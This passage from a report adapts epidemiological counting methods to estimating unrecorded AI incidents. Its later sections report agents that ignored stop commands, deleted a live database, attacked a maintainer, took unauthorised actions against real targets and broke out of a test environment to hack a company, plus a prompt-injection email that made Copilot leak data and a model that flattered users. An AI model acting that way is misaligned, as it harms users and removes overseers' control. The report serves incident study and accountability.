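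Croatia's three registers contained 662 tuberculosis cases, of which 489 were in the official notifications. The model with a term for every pair of registers scored best on a standard measure that balances fit against complexity. It gave an estimate of 1,705 more cases missing from all three registers (95% confidence interval 707 to 4,114), which the researchers called implausibly high. Of the 173 cases that nobody had notified, 140 were only in the hospital register. If some of those patients did not have tuberculosis, or if the researchers failed to match their records across registers, that alone could have inflated the estimate.

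Specialists could easily see that the Croatian result was implausible because they know roughly how common tuberculosis is in Europe. Nobody has comparable knowledge about AI incidents, so if a model estimated that the databases had missed 20,000 incidents, or 200,000, an analyst would have no obvious reason to reject either figure.

Outside evidence can sometimes provide a check. *Completeness of tuberculosis case notifications in Germany in 2013–2017* (Domaszewska, Karo and colleagues, 2020) had only two lists of individual cases, so it also compared the consumption of pyrazinamide, an important tuberculosis drug, with the amount that the notified patients should have needed. Consumption far above that amount would have suggested that many patients were missing from the notifications. Bank refunds to victims might provide the same kind of check for voice-cloning scams, if banks recorded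 how each scam worked.

Capture-recapture estimates can be unreliable when the lists share few cases, even if the lists are separate. *Using the capture-recapture method to estimate the human immunodeficiency virus-positive population* used three incomplete sources with relatively few patients in common, and its confidence interval was wide. According to the paper, such models are likely to become unstable with so little overlap. AI databases would often have the same problem with narrow questions. For example, the search for individual cases of self-harm involving chatbots in 2025 found six in the AIID and three in AIM, far too few for a reliable estimate.

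Published studies do not always test the assumptions. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* reviewed nine capture-recapture studies, eight of which compared hospital data with only one other source. Researchers cannot tell from two lists alone whether the lists depend on each other, so in those eight studies they had to rely on what they knew about how the data were produced. The review lists no check of any assumption for a hantavirus study, which estimated that the hospital data contained 37% of cases. A study of malaria deaths used three sources and checked the case definition, the independence of the sources and whether all deaths were equally likely to be captured.

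### A dispute over deaths in Peru

When researchers estimate war deaths, their choice of model can change who appears responsible for most of them. Peru's Truth and Reconciliation Commission estimated in 2003 that about 69,000 people had died or disappeared in the country's internal conflict between 1980 and 2000, nearly three times the number on its lists. The commission attributed the largest share of the deaths to the Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla group.

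Several of the lists came from organisations that concentrated on abuses by the state, so few of the Shining Path's victims appeared on more than one list. The commission's statisticians therefore estimated those deaths indirectly, by subtracting one estimate from another. In 2019 the economist Silvio Rendón reanalysed the records and estimated the Shining Path's victims directly. He estimated about 48,000 deaths in total and concluded that the state had killed more people than the Shining Path. Daniel Manrique-Vallier and Patrick Ball, who had worked on the original estimate, published a rebuttal in the same journal.

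Both sides agreed that many victims were missing from the lists, but they disagreed about how to estimate the number of victims in a group that most of the lists barely covered. An analyst would face the same choice with AI incidents when combining a fact-checkers' list full of deepfakes with a regulator's list of discriminatory hiring tools. Almost no incidents would appear on both lists, so the estimated proportion of each kind of harm would depend largely on the statistical model.

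### Lists that depend less on the press

The most promising list to pair with a news-based database is one that collects its cases in another way. Meurs et al. (2025) linked several data sources to estimate how many ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, occurred in the Netherlands from 2019 to 2022. They also examined how reporting varied with business size and between sources. Their study is a close parallel because ransomware victims, like companies whose AI has failed, often prefer to stay silent.

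| List to pair with a news database | How a case gets there without the press | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance claims | The policyholder wants compensation | Reporters also prefer large losses |
| Hospital records | An injured person needs treatment | Doctors may not know that AI was involved |
| Companies' crash reports | The car transmits data | Companies also learn of crashes from the press |
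| Court records | Someone sues | Reporters find many of their stories in lawsuits |

Insurance claims are a useful source because a company that would never announce a failure still has a reason to tell its insurer. They cover only insured losses above the policy's excess, so the estimate would exclude other AI harm. An insurer could keep its claims confidential by matching them against a public database itself and releasing only the number of claims, the number of matches and the case definition it used.

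Hospital records work best where another source can establish AI's role. Hospital records show that a patient was hit by a car, and a police report can show that the car was driving itself. But a patient who took harmful advice from a chatbot may never mention it. A hospital list of such cases would miss many of the same people that newspapers miss, and the estimate would again be too low.

Court records are less independent of the AIID than they look. A lawsuit often prompts the first news report about a harm, so many court cases would be in the AIID for that reason alone. An analyst could leave out incidents that the press discovered through the lawsuit, if that is clear from the articles.

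Self-driving cars are probably the best place to start, because companies report on the federal form how they learned of each crash. In the earlier example of 100 crashes, the AIID had 20 and companies reported 68, including all 20, so a naive estimate is 20 × 68 / 20 = 68. Without the 8 company reports based only on press coverage, the estimate is 20 × 60 / 12 = 100, which is correct. The estimate would be too low if the press and the cars' equipment tended to miss the same minor crashes, and too high if violent crashes disabled the equipment.

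AIM may eventually contain several usable lists of its own. The OECD is developing a process for open submissions and plans to add court rulings and decisions by supervisory authorities. To measure the overlap between news, submissions and official decisions, researchers would need the OECD to label every route by which an incident arrived, including those that merely confirm an existing entry, instead of keeping only the first and discarding the rest as duplicates.

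## Checking counts with sentinel sites and surveys

Public health agencies often choose a few "sentinel sites" in advance, search each one for cases in the same way, and infer from them what is happening elsewhere. Capture-recapture instead relies on lists that other people compiled for their own purposes. A sentinel school or clinic would record a case whether or not journalists heard of it, so its count can show how much a news-based database misses. Mengesha and colleagues note that sources dedicated to one field tend to be more representative than news databases, but do not exist for every kind of harm.

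### Clinics that track influenza

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tracks influenza partly through ILINet, a network of about 4,000 clinics and other outpatient providers. Every week, these providers report how many patients they saw with an influenza-like illness and how many they saw in total. The total is a denominator, which AI incident databases lack.

CDC's *U.S. Influenza Surveillance* defines a case as a fever of at least 37.8°C with a cough, a sore throat or both. Staff can apply this definition without a laboratory test, but it also picks up other respiratory infections. Sentinel providers in North Carolina therefore also send up to 10 specimens for testing, according to the state health department's *For Providers* page.

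CDC weights each state's percentage of visits for influenza-like illness by the state's population, so that a state with many participating clinics does not dominate the national figure. If the percentage is 5% in a state of 10 million people and 3% in a state of 30 million, the combined figure is 3.5%. CDC then compares the national percentage with a baseline, which is two standard deviations above the average for weeks with little influenza over three seasons. The national baseline for 2025–26 is 3.1%. Regional baselines run from 2.0% around Nebraska to 4.5% around New York, so 4% would be above the baseline in Nebraska's region but below it in New York's.

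The clinics are not a random sample, and CDC warns that they may over-represent some groups of patients. Weighting by state corrects only the mix of states, not the mix of clinics within each state. ILINet can show when influenza is rising or falling, but researchers cannot scale its cases up to a national total. Even the trend is comparable over time only if the case definition stays the same. Since the 2021–22 season, the definition has included patients whose symptoms have a known cause other than influenza, which makes earlier percentages harder to compare with later ones.

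### A random sample of emergency departments

The National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS) can support national totals because its designers chose the hospitals at random. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) uses it to estimate how many people go to an emergency department with injuries linked to products such as toys and lawnmowers. At the end of each day, a coordinator in each hospital reads all emergency records and selects cases that meet written criteria. The coordinator then gives each case a product code and a short description, according to CPSC's *NEISS Frequently Asked Questions*.

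In a probability sample like this, every hospital has a known chance of selection. The weight of each case is one divided by that chance. CPSC's *Supporting Statement for Collection of Information* gives the numbers of hospitals, from which the weights can be calculated.

| Type of hospital | In the country | In the sample | Injuries that one case represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's | 65 | 8 | 8 |
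| Small | 2,984 | 43 | 69 |
| Medium | 860 | 26 | 33 |
| Large | 528 | 12 | 44 |
| Very large | 286 | 11 | 26 |

CPSC also adjusts these basic weights for changes in the number of emergency visits and for hospitals that fail to report.

Ranking products by unweighted case counts can put them in the wrong order. In 2023 the sample contained more injuries from toys (6,099) than from yard and garden equipment (5,431), but the national estimates were about 185,000 for toys and 261,000 for yard and garden equipment. This is probably because many children with toy injuries went to children's hospitals, where each case has a low weight.

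CPSC does not publish an estimate on its website if it rests on fewer than 20 cases, is below 1,200 injuries, or has a coefficient of variation above 33%. The coefficient of variation is the standard error, a measure of chance variation, divided by the estimate. Anyone planning sentinel sites for AI harm could adopt the same rules.

A random sample can also shrink and become less representative over time. When a hospital leaves, CPSC staff try to recruit the nearest one of similar size, then the next nearest, until one agrees. Hospitals that agree may differ from those that refuse. By July 2026, the sample had fallen from 100 hospitals to roughly 70, and 14 states had none, according to CPSC (2026).

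NEISS also no longer collects the records that would have been most useful for studying AI harms. From 2000, an expanded version included motor vehicle injuries and suicide attempts, so researchers could have searched it for crashes involving self-driving cars or self-harm after conversations with a chatbot. Connecticut Public (2025) reported that this expanded collection ended in April 2025 because of staff cuts at CDC. After that, CPSC collected only product injuries.

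A replacement, NEISS-R, is due by the start of 2027. It will collect data electronically from hospitals in all 50 states, which should make rare injuries easier to find. But Seitz, Rosenfeld and Tahir (2026), in *Trump Administration Demands Hospitals Share Emergency Room Records*, reported that CPSC was pressing hospitals for patients' records, including those for injuries unrelated to products. A September letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026) objects that the old system worked for decades without names, birthdates or addresses. CPSC says NEISS-R will support removing identifying details before data reach the agency. Griffin (2026), in *Modernization or Misstep?*, an article for the Consumer Federation of America, notes that a private contractor would receive the identifiable records first.

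The American Hospital Association (2026) wants participation to remain voluntary because hospitals already have to file many reports. Voluntary participation would spare hospitals some work, but the sample becomes less random as more of them refuse.

### From confirmed cases to all cases

Even a perfect sample of hospitals misses people who never go to one. Food-poisoning researchers correct for this with multipliers. Scallan, Hoekstra and colleagues (2011), in *Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States*, list the steps between an illness and an official record: the person seeks care and gives a specimen, a laboratory tests for the right germ and finds it, and someone reports the result. The multiplier is one divided by the share of cases that complete every step.

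They estimated the first two steps from telephone-style population surveys because clinic records omit people who stay at home. Among people with bloody diarrhoea, 35% sought care, and 36% of those gave a specimen. For other diarrhoea, the figures were 18% and 19%.

Bloody: 1 / (0.35 × 0.36) = about 8

Not bloody: 1 / (0.18 × 0.19) = about 29

Before any adjustment for laboratory errors, each specimen from a severe case represents 8 such cases, and each specimen from a milder case represents 29. A single multiplier for all diarrhoea would overestimate the severe cases and underestimate the milder ones.

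The same applies between diseases. Scallan Walter, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States*, used a multiplier of 1.7 for invasive *Listeria* infections, which usually put people in hospital, about 39 for *Salmonella*, and 52.8 for *Campylobacter*, a common cause of diarrhoea. For *Campylobacter* they started with 72,218 laboratory-confirmed cases, a national figure projected from ten closely monitored sites that cover about 15% of the population. They removed the 19% of infections that people caught abroad and kept the 57% of the remainder that came from food:

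72,218 × 52.8 × 0.81 × 0.57 = about 1.8 million illnesses

The researchers ran the calculation 10,000 times with different plausible inputs and published the average, 1.87 million. Most results fell between 0.7 and 3.8 million, a fivefold range even though agencies have monitored the disease closely for years.

Multipliers also go out of date. The 2011 paper's multiplier for *Campylobacter* was 30.3. CDC has linked newer tests, which detect a germ's genetic material, to higher reported incidence of several infections. When tests find a larger share of cases, the old multiplier is too high. The survey behind the latest multipliers ended in July 2019, according to CDC's *Burden of Foodborne Illness in the United States*.

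For AI, this rules out using a single multiplier for a whole incident database. Robotaxi deaths might need a multiplier close to 1, while wrongly refused loans might need one in the thousands.

### A worked example: deepfake abuse in schools

Suppose that a country has 5,000 schools and wants to know how many pupils other people targeted with sexual deepfakes in one school year. Researchers choose 50 schools at random. A trained member of staff in each school searches the disciplinary, counselling and safeguarding records with the same case definition, and the schools find 20 targeted pupils in total. Each school represents 100 schools, so the national estimate is

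20 × 5,000 / 50 = 2,000.

If an incident database has records of 40 targeted pupils from the same schools and year, it captured about 2% of them (40 / 2,000). The national total of 2,000 is estimated from 20 cases, so its 95% confidence interval is about 1,220 to 3,090. If chance is the only source of error, the database captured between 1.3% and 3.3% of targeted pupils.

The random choice of schools is essential. If the researchers had accepted the first 50 volunteers, schools with a recent scandal might have been more or less likely to join than others. Yearly reports from the same volunteers could still show a trend, but the researchers couldn't use them to estimate the total across all schools.

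The interval of 1.3% to 3.3% also assumes that cases occur independently, but one pupil with a "nudify" app may target several classmates. Suppose the 20 cases come from four schools with five victims each. The estimate is still 2,000, but it is now based on four independent events instead of 20. The interval widens to about 550 to 5,100, and the database's share could be from 0.8% to 7%. The coefficient of variation rises from 22% to about 50%, which is too high for the estimate to be published under CPSC's rules. The researchers would need about 250 schools to regain the original precision.

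Clustering also makes the choice of unit important. Four incidents in 50 schools imply 400 incidents nationally. If each of the database's 40 entries describes one school's incident, it captured 10% of incidents. An analyst who compared those 40 entries with the 2,000 victims would wrongly conclude that the database captured 2%.

### Asking the pupils

School records omit pupils who told no one. If an anonymous survey found that only a quarter of targeted pupils had told their school, the multiplier would be 4, which would raise the national estimate to 8,000 and lower the database's share to 0.5%. The multiplier is uncertain, too. If the true share who told their school could be anywhere between 15% and 40%, the estimate would range from 5,000 to about 13,300, before any allowance for chance or clustering.

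Surveys can find harms that victims never reported, as they have for consumer fraud, but they miss victims who don't know about the harm, such as pupils unaware that a fake image of them exists.

Surveys also work badly for rare harms, because a few false reports can outnumber the true ones. If the 5,000 schools have 1,000 pupils each, the 8,000 targeted pupils are 0.16% of 5 million. A random survey of 10,000 pupils would include about 16 of them. If only 0.5% of the other pupils ticked "yes" as a joke or by mistake, they would add 50 false cases, and the survey would put the rate at 0.66%, about four times the true rate. Follow-up questions about when it happened and how the pupil found out would remove some of the false answers.

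The wording of the question can change the result as much as the sampling. "Has anyone used AI to make a sexual image of you in the past 12 months?" counts victims in one year. Answers to "Has this ever happened to you?" cannot be compared with one year of database entries. "Do you know someone this has happened to?" can produce a very high percentage from very few victims, since a whole class may know the same person. An online panel of volunteers has the same weakness as a group of volunteer schools, even after weighting by age and sex.

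### Hotline reports of AI-generated abuse

The closest thing to a national count of sexual deepfakes of children in the United States comes from the CyberTipline, a hotline for suspected child sexual exploitation. The non-profit National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs it. US technology companies must report any child sexual abuse material they become aware of, and the public can also send reports.

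According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, reports linked to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon accounted for about three-quarters of the 22-fold rise in 2025. It scanned billions of items from the public web before using them to train its models, and reported 1,098,047 possible matches with abuse material. After human review, it found that 99.6% were false positives and retracted them, leaving 4,376 confirmed.

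Even the confirmed items were not AI-generated. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that NCMEC's form had a single box labelled "Generative AI". A company could tick it for a newly generated image, a text request that its software had refused, or an old photograph in training data. In the first half of 2025, Amazon filed 380,000 of the 485,000 reports with that box ticked. A newspaper ran a headline saying that AI-generated images of abuse were "flooding the internet", and the press release for a Senate bill cited the article. Amazon's explanation became public about six months later, when Bloomberg investigated.

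The size of the problem in 2025 depends on which reports are counted.

| Reports counted | Number in 2025 |
|---|---|
| All reports linked to generative AI | 1.5 million |
| The same without Amazon's scans of training data | roughly 330,000 to 400,000 |
| Users who possessed or generated AI abuse material, tried to, or used AI on an existing abuse file | more than 182,000 |
| Only users who generated or possessed such material | more than 7,000 |

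The second row is a range because NCMEC's rounded categories don't add up to its total. It is still five or six times the 2024 figure of 67,000. Growth outside Amazon may have been even faster, because the 2024 figure may include some or all of the 30,759 reports that Amazon's AI division filed that year.

Pfefferkorn concluded in January 2026 that companies were reporting very little AI-generated material. The 7,000 reports in the last row are consistent with that conclusion. But another 145,000 reports concern people who used AI to alter or otherwise engage with an existing abuse file, and more than 133,000 contain too little information to classify. The evidence supports a real increase in reported misuse but does not establish that it was 22-fold.

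Changes in reporting affect other categories too. In 2025, reports of online enticement rose 158% and reports of child sex trafficking rose 323%. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* attributes part of both rises to a 2024 law that required companies to report these crimes. Five companies supplied more than three-quarters of all reports, so a new filter at any one of them could change the national trend.

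The hotline is better at establishing that harm occurred. NCMEC has identified more than 275 victims of AI-generated abuse material since 2023, so at least that many children have been harmed. Its trained staff, who examine the files, have also labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while companies flagged only about 11,000 on the forms they filled in over the same period.

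### Posts on X about AI agents

Some researchers watch a social media site for AI harm. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X for evidence of AI systems that acted against their users' wishes or concealed what they were doing. Between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026, they collected posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting deception or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chatbot conversation.

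| Step | Remaining |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that a fast language model considered possibly relevant | 183,420 |
| Posts that a stronger model scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 |
| Separate incidents after removal of duplicates | 698 |

In one incident, an AI agent deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails and ignored repeated commands to stop. In the highest-scoring incident, an agent submitted code to a widely used software project. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post attacking the maintainer.

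The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. The number of possibly relevant posts rose by a factor of only 1.7, so more discussion probably does not explain the whole rise. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say agents may have misbehaved more often, people may have used them more, or users may have posted better evidence.

An ILINet clinic reports its total number of patients, but nobody outside the AI companies knows how many agent sessions the posts on X are drawn from. X's users are also not typical. Shaffer Shane and colleagues chose the site because many professionals who use AI and people interested in AI safety post there. A programmer who loses a database may share a screenshot within minutes, but an office worker may not notice that an agent has altered a spreadsheet.

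The count also depends heavily on the minimum score for inclusion. Of the 698 incidents, 516 (74%) scored exactly 5, the minimum. On a test set of 52 posts, the model's scores agreed with the human consensus about as well as two experts' scores agreed with each other, but a slightly stricter model could still have removed most of the incidents. Screenshots can also be fake, though the researchers instructed the model to give doubtful ones lower scores.

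The search is most useful for finding kinds of failure that news-based databases miss. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that such incidents were under-represented in the AI Incident Database. An AI company could estimate how common these incidents are by having reviewers examine a random sample of agent sessions, including those nobody complained about.

### Choosing sites for AI harms

No single type of site would be suitable for every AI harm.

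| Site | Cases it could find | Privacy | Cost | Can staff recognise AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | Injuries that need treatment | Sensitive medical records | High if staff read every record | Often for vehicles, rarely for chatbots |
| Schools | Deepfake abuse that pupils report | Children's records; small counts could identify a victim | Low per school, but many schools are needed | Often, because the victim knows the image is fake |
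| Banks' fraud desks | Scams that customers report | Banks can release totals only | Low, because banks already log fraud | Poorly, especially after a phone call |
| Courts | Disputes that reach a judge | Many records are already public | Moderate, because someone must read the filings | Well, if the case is about AI |
| Helplines | People who ask for help | Callers may need anonymity | Low, with one extra question | Only if the caller knows |

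Hospitals have the best existing infrastructure for sentinel sites. About 83% of US emergency departments already send data to a national monitoring system, often within 24 hours. But a diagnosis of a suicide attempt does not show whether a chatbot was involved, so staff would have to ask patients.

Schools and banks look like the best first sentinel sites, because most of the victims who contact them know that something has happened. Schools could measure deepfake abuse with the design described above. Banks see many more cases, but their staff often cannot tell whether a voice on the phone was cloned.

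Investigating a random subset of cases could partly solve this problem. CPSC follows up some NEISS cases with interviews, and Tark (2026), in *Micromobility Products-Related Deaths, Injuries, and Hazard Patterns*, compares the scooter codes in hospital records with the products that investigators verified. A bank could check scam reports in the same way. Suppose that staff mark 30 of 1,000 reports as involving AI and investigators confirm all 30. The investigators then examine 100 of the other 970 at random and find AI in 10. That implies about 97 missed cases, for a total of about 127. Reaching the victims is difficult, though. CPSC completes only about 11% of the investigations it selects from hospital cases, and the people who respond may not be typical.

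Some proposals rely on voluntary reports instead of chosen sites. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers build a shared incident database with standard categories. They also recommend that NIST, the US standards agency, run a voluntary, anonymous reporting system modelled on NASA's system for aviation. Both would add cases that newspapers miss, though they would not be probability samples.

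None of these sites would reliably find people whom software wrongly refused a job, a loan or a benefit. For those harms, investigators would have to sample decisions instead of victims. Suppose that a welfare agency's software refuses 40,000 claims a year, and experienced officials re-examine 500 of them at random without seeing the software's decision. If they find that 25 refusals (5%) were wrong, the software wrongly refused about 2,000 people, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1,300 to 2,900. This method doesn't rely on complaints, but it does require access to the agency's files.

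## What the records show without being counted

Some questions about AI harm can be answered even if a database is missing many incidents. A few well-documented cases may be enough to show that a harm is possible, how it happened or how a company reacted.

### One case can prove that a harm is possible

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line. In July 2025 a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database after repeated instructions not to change anything. If the account is accurate, it shows that clear instructions do not always stop such an agent, however many similar cases went unrecorded.

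*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public records about AI agents and similar systems, including the Replit case. It separates harms that somebody suffered from weaknesses that researchers only demonstrated. For example, researchers showed in June 2025 that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak private data even if the user never clicked on it. This proved the attack was possible, but nobody documented a customer losing data. Actual harm occurred in 184 of the 487 records (38%). That share is a poor measure of how dangerous agents are, because 285 of the records are vulnerability reports or research demonstrations, and only five of those involved actual harm.

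An existence proof also needs a reliable source. Kumar and colleagues require a quotation from a source they could retrieve, which shows that somebody made a claim but not that every detail is true. Records from the people who ran the system are usually stronger evidence. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, ran one cybersecurity test 122 times in 2026. In 10 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. There were 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. The rate of 10 in 122 applies to that test, in which the institute had switched off some safeguards, and not to everyday use.

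Even the institute could not immediately explain the behaviour. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), its researchers did not yet know in August "when the agent understood it was taking real world action". The institute replayed the scenario and reported in October that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. So a mistaken belief that the target was fictional is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

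Drug-safety researchers have a similar test, called re-challenge. If a symptom disappears when a patient stops taking a drug and returns when the patient takes it again, the drug probably caused it. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* describes this as one of the strongest types of evidence for causation. Investigators can replay an AI incident many times without endangering anyone, but only if they have the same version of the system and know what information it received.

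### The records that investigators need

News reports rarely contain that information. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of an internal test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed the attack but had not explained how the models worked together or which internal controls had failed. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who has since left, asked whether the main agent had known what its subordinate agents were doing. OpenAI promised a technical report, but most incidents never get one.

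Missing details can make different failures look the same. Paeth and colleagues compare a self-driving car that braked unexpectedly on a highway with one that misidentified a stop sign. An engineer would need to fix different things in each car, but a brief news story might describe both as a crash.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the possible causes of an agent incident into three kinds and applies this scheme to the Copilot weakness.

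| Kind of cause | Possible cause in the Copilot case | Records that could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| System | The software around the model did not filter out the malicious email | System documentation and a log of changes |
| Context | The inbox contained hidden instructions from an attacker | The email and everything else the model received |
| Error by the agent | The model mistook the instructions for a user's request, or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway | The model's written reasoning, outputs and actions |

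*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to identify what else a report on an attack against an agent should include. It recommends recording what the agent read from and wrote to its memory, who delegated each task, whose permissions the agent used, and how much autonomy it had in practice as well as by design. An attacker may plant instructions in an agent's memory months before they cause harm. The EU's AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, so the evidence could be gone by the time anyone notices.

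Complete logs would not settle every case. A model's written reasoning does not always match how it reached its answer, and a compromised agent might alter its own logs. Ezell and colleagues also point out that OpenAI, with full access to its own system, could offer only a hypothesis about why an April 2025 update had led GPT-4o to flatter its users.

### How companies and the public respond

News reports are better at showing what people did after an incident. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed the 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the AIID in March 2025. The paper concluded that the database had fallen short of its original aim of helping engineers avoid each other's mistakes, but was a valuable record of how companies, regulators and the public react to incidents.

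Since 2023 the AIID's editors have tagged some reports as containing an official response from a company or agency responsible for the AI. Richards and colleagues read the 163 tagged reports, which covered 48 incidents, and found that only five contained one. The five included a Microsoft blog post about Tay, a chatbot that had posted racist messages, and a security company's report about a robot that had collided with a toddler. The companies promised to improve but did not explain what they had learned or would do differently. Many of the other tagged reports recorded reactions from victims, campaigners and lawmakers, or comments journalists had obtained from a company.

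Richards and colleagues found signs that incidents drew more responses when the responsible company was unknown, the opposite of what they expected. Incidents with no known developer or deployer (the organisation that puts a system into use) made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of the incidents with tagged responses. Most of these unattributed incidents involved deepfakes. In one, fake nude images of pupils circulated at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey. Parents organised meetings, a pupil and her mother lobbied in Washington, and two members of Congress reintroduced a bill against such images. Richards and colleagues suggest that people demanded new laws because victims had nobody to hold responsible.

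The evidence on known companies is weaker. Incidents in which one organisation had both developed and deployed the AI made up 45% of the database but 33% of the incidents with responses. That is 16 of 48 incidents, when about 22 would be expected, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. Richards and colleagues also offer tentative evidence that companies respond more seriously when they harm an organisation, though a comparison of two cases cannot establish this. Microsoft published a blog post after Tay offended users, but opened an official investigation within a month when another of its systems harmed an organisation.

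Researchers can also use individual incidents to look for gaps in the law, since a single serious incident that no rule covers is enough to reveal one. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) treats incidents as stress tests of whether regulatory duties apply when a system causes harm.

### Disproportion as an early warning

Drug regulators learn of only some side effects, so they look for disproportion, meaning a side effect that makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* explains that analysts usually compare that share with the share in the rest of the same database. An analyst could do the same with AI incidents. If a database had 200 entries about chatbots and 1,200 about other systems, the analyst could check whether a type of harm made up a larger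 share of the chatbot entries than of the others.

| | Self-harm | Other harms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Other systems | 30 | 1,170 | 1,200 |

The reporting odds ratio divides the odds that a chatbot entry involves self-harm by the odds for other systems:

(40 / 160) / (30 / 1,170) = 9.75

*Drug-Associated Rhabdomyolysis in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS)* (2025), a study of drugs and muscle breakdown, gives the standard formula for the 95% confidence interval:

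exp(ln 9.75 ± 1.96 × √(1/40 + 1/160 + 1/30 + 1/1,170)) = 5.9 to 16.1

The chatbot example easily passes the European Medicines Agency's test for disproportion, which requires at least five cases and a lower limit above 1, according to *Safety Profiles Related to Dosing Errors of Rapid-Acting Insulin Analogs*. But an analyst who checks many combinations of system and harm will find some false signals. Among 200 combinations with no real association, about five would have a lower limit above 1 by chance. The muscle-breakdown study therefore also required more than 100 cases per drug and a stricter significance test. With 40 cases, the chatbot example would not meet that case minimum.

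Some kinds of incomplete detection don't affect the ratio. If the database missed half of all chatbot incidents, whatever the harm, both chatbot numbers would halve and the ratio would still be 9.75. The ratio would also stay the same if self-harm were equally hard to detect for every kind of system.

Publicity about one particular combination does distort it. Suppose that news coverage of lawsuits made chatbot self-harm cases five times likelier to be recorded than they would otherwise have been, and had no effect on the other three groups. Without the publicity there would have been 8 such entries instead of 40, and the corrected ratio is

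(8 / 160) / (30 / 1,170) = 1.95.

Nobody has measured how much publicity affects recording, but if it made these cases ten times more likely to be recorded, the corrected ratio would be just below 1 and the signal would disappear.

The ratio also depends on the comparison group. About half of the AIID's recent entries involve deepfakes, which may rarely lead to recorded self-harm. If 700 of the 1,200 other entries were about deepfakes and only 2 of those involved self-harm, leaving them out would lower the uncorrected ratio from 9.75 to 4.2. A few products can also dominate a database. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* found 943 reports of problems with AI medical devices in US data, and the vast majority concerned two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor. Drug-safety researchers often compare a drug with others for the same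 condition. An analyst of AI incidents could similarly compare companion chatbots with general-purpose ones.

A high ratio is a reason to investigate, but it is not a rate of harm. If a developer prevented three-quarters of the other chatbot harms, those entries would fall from 160 to 40 and the ratio would rise to 39, even though no more people had harmed themselves. An analyst who finds a signal should first read the entries and remove duplicates, then look for evidence of causation and an estimate of how many people use the system.

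Nobody appears to have published a reporting odds ratio for an AI incident database. The closest work, *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025), proposes collecting complaints about a single system and testing whether any group is over-represented. Suppose a group's share of the complaints is 1.75 times its share of the people who use the system. If the group files at most 1.25 times as many complaints per harm as the average, its risk of harm is at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times the average. The method correctly identified groups known to be at higher risk in data on vaccine side effects and mortgage decisions. It requires knowing who uses the system, and Dai and colleagues explicitly exclude catalogues like the AIID, which mostly record one-off events.

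### What an empty search shows

A search that finds no entries is weak evidence that a harm is absent. If each incident independently has a 1% chance of entering the database, the chance that 100 real incidents leave no entry is

0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37%.

It takes about 300 incidents to bring that chance down to 5%.

| Capture probability | Incidents needed before an empty search has only a 5% chance |
|---|---|
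| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 |

Reporters rarely miss robotaxi deaths, so an empty search is fairly good evidence that there have not been dozens of them. An empty search for wrongly refused loans is almost no evidence about how many there have been. The chance of finding nothing when incidents have occurred is even higher than the table suggests if incidents tend to stay hidden together, for example because one company settles all its cases confidentially.

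Official records can also contain no reports about a product. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices and found reports of adverse events for only 36 (5.2%). Some of the other 655 may have worked safely, some may have had few users, and some may have failed without anyone recognising or reporting it.

A systematic search of complete records is more informative. After four incidents in which Claude models accidentally had internet access during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic scanned test transcripts for signs of such access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. Finding the known incidents is a useful check, but there were only four. A search that catches only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time, and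 unknown incidents may be harder to find than known ones.

### Vivid cases and priorities

Even an accurate account of one incident can distract people from more common or more serious harms. Fortune (2026) called OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face hack "terrifying" and asked whether it would finally lead to AI safety regulation. The hack may justify new rules, but it does not show that escaping agents deserve more attention than faulty benefit decisions, which rarely make such dramatic news.

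Richards and colleagues found examples of this imbalance. Lawmakers debating deepfakes concentrated on punishing the people who make them and largely overlooked how social media companies help those people stay anonymous. The researchers found only one tagged response to the harms that governments' AI systems caused the public, including wrongful arrests, even though the responsible agencies were known. Counting entries does not solve the problem, because a prolific source can dominate the count. Of the 336 records in Kumar and colleagues' main group, 24% involved actual harm, but the share rose to 40% without the ten websites that had supplied the most records.

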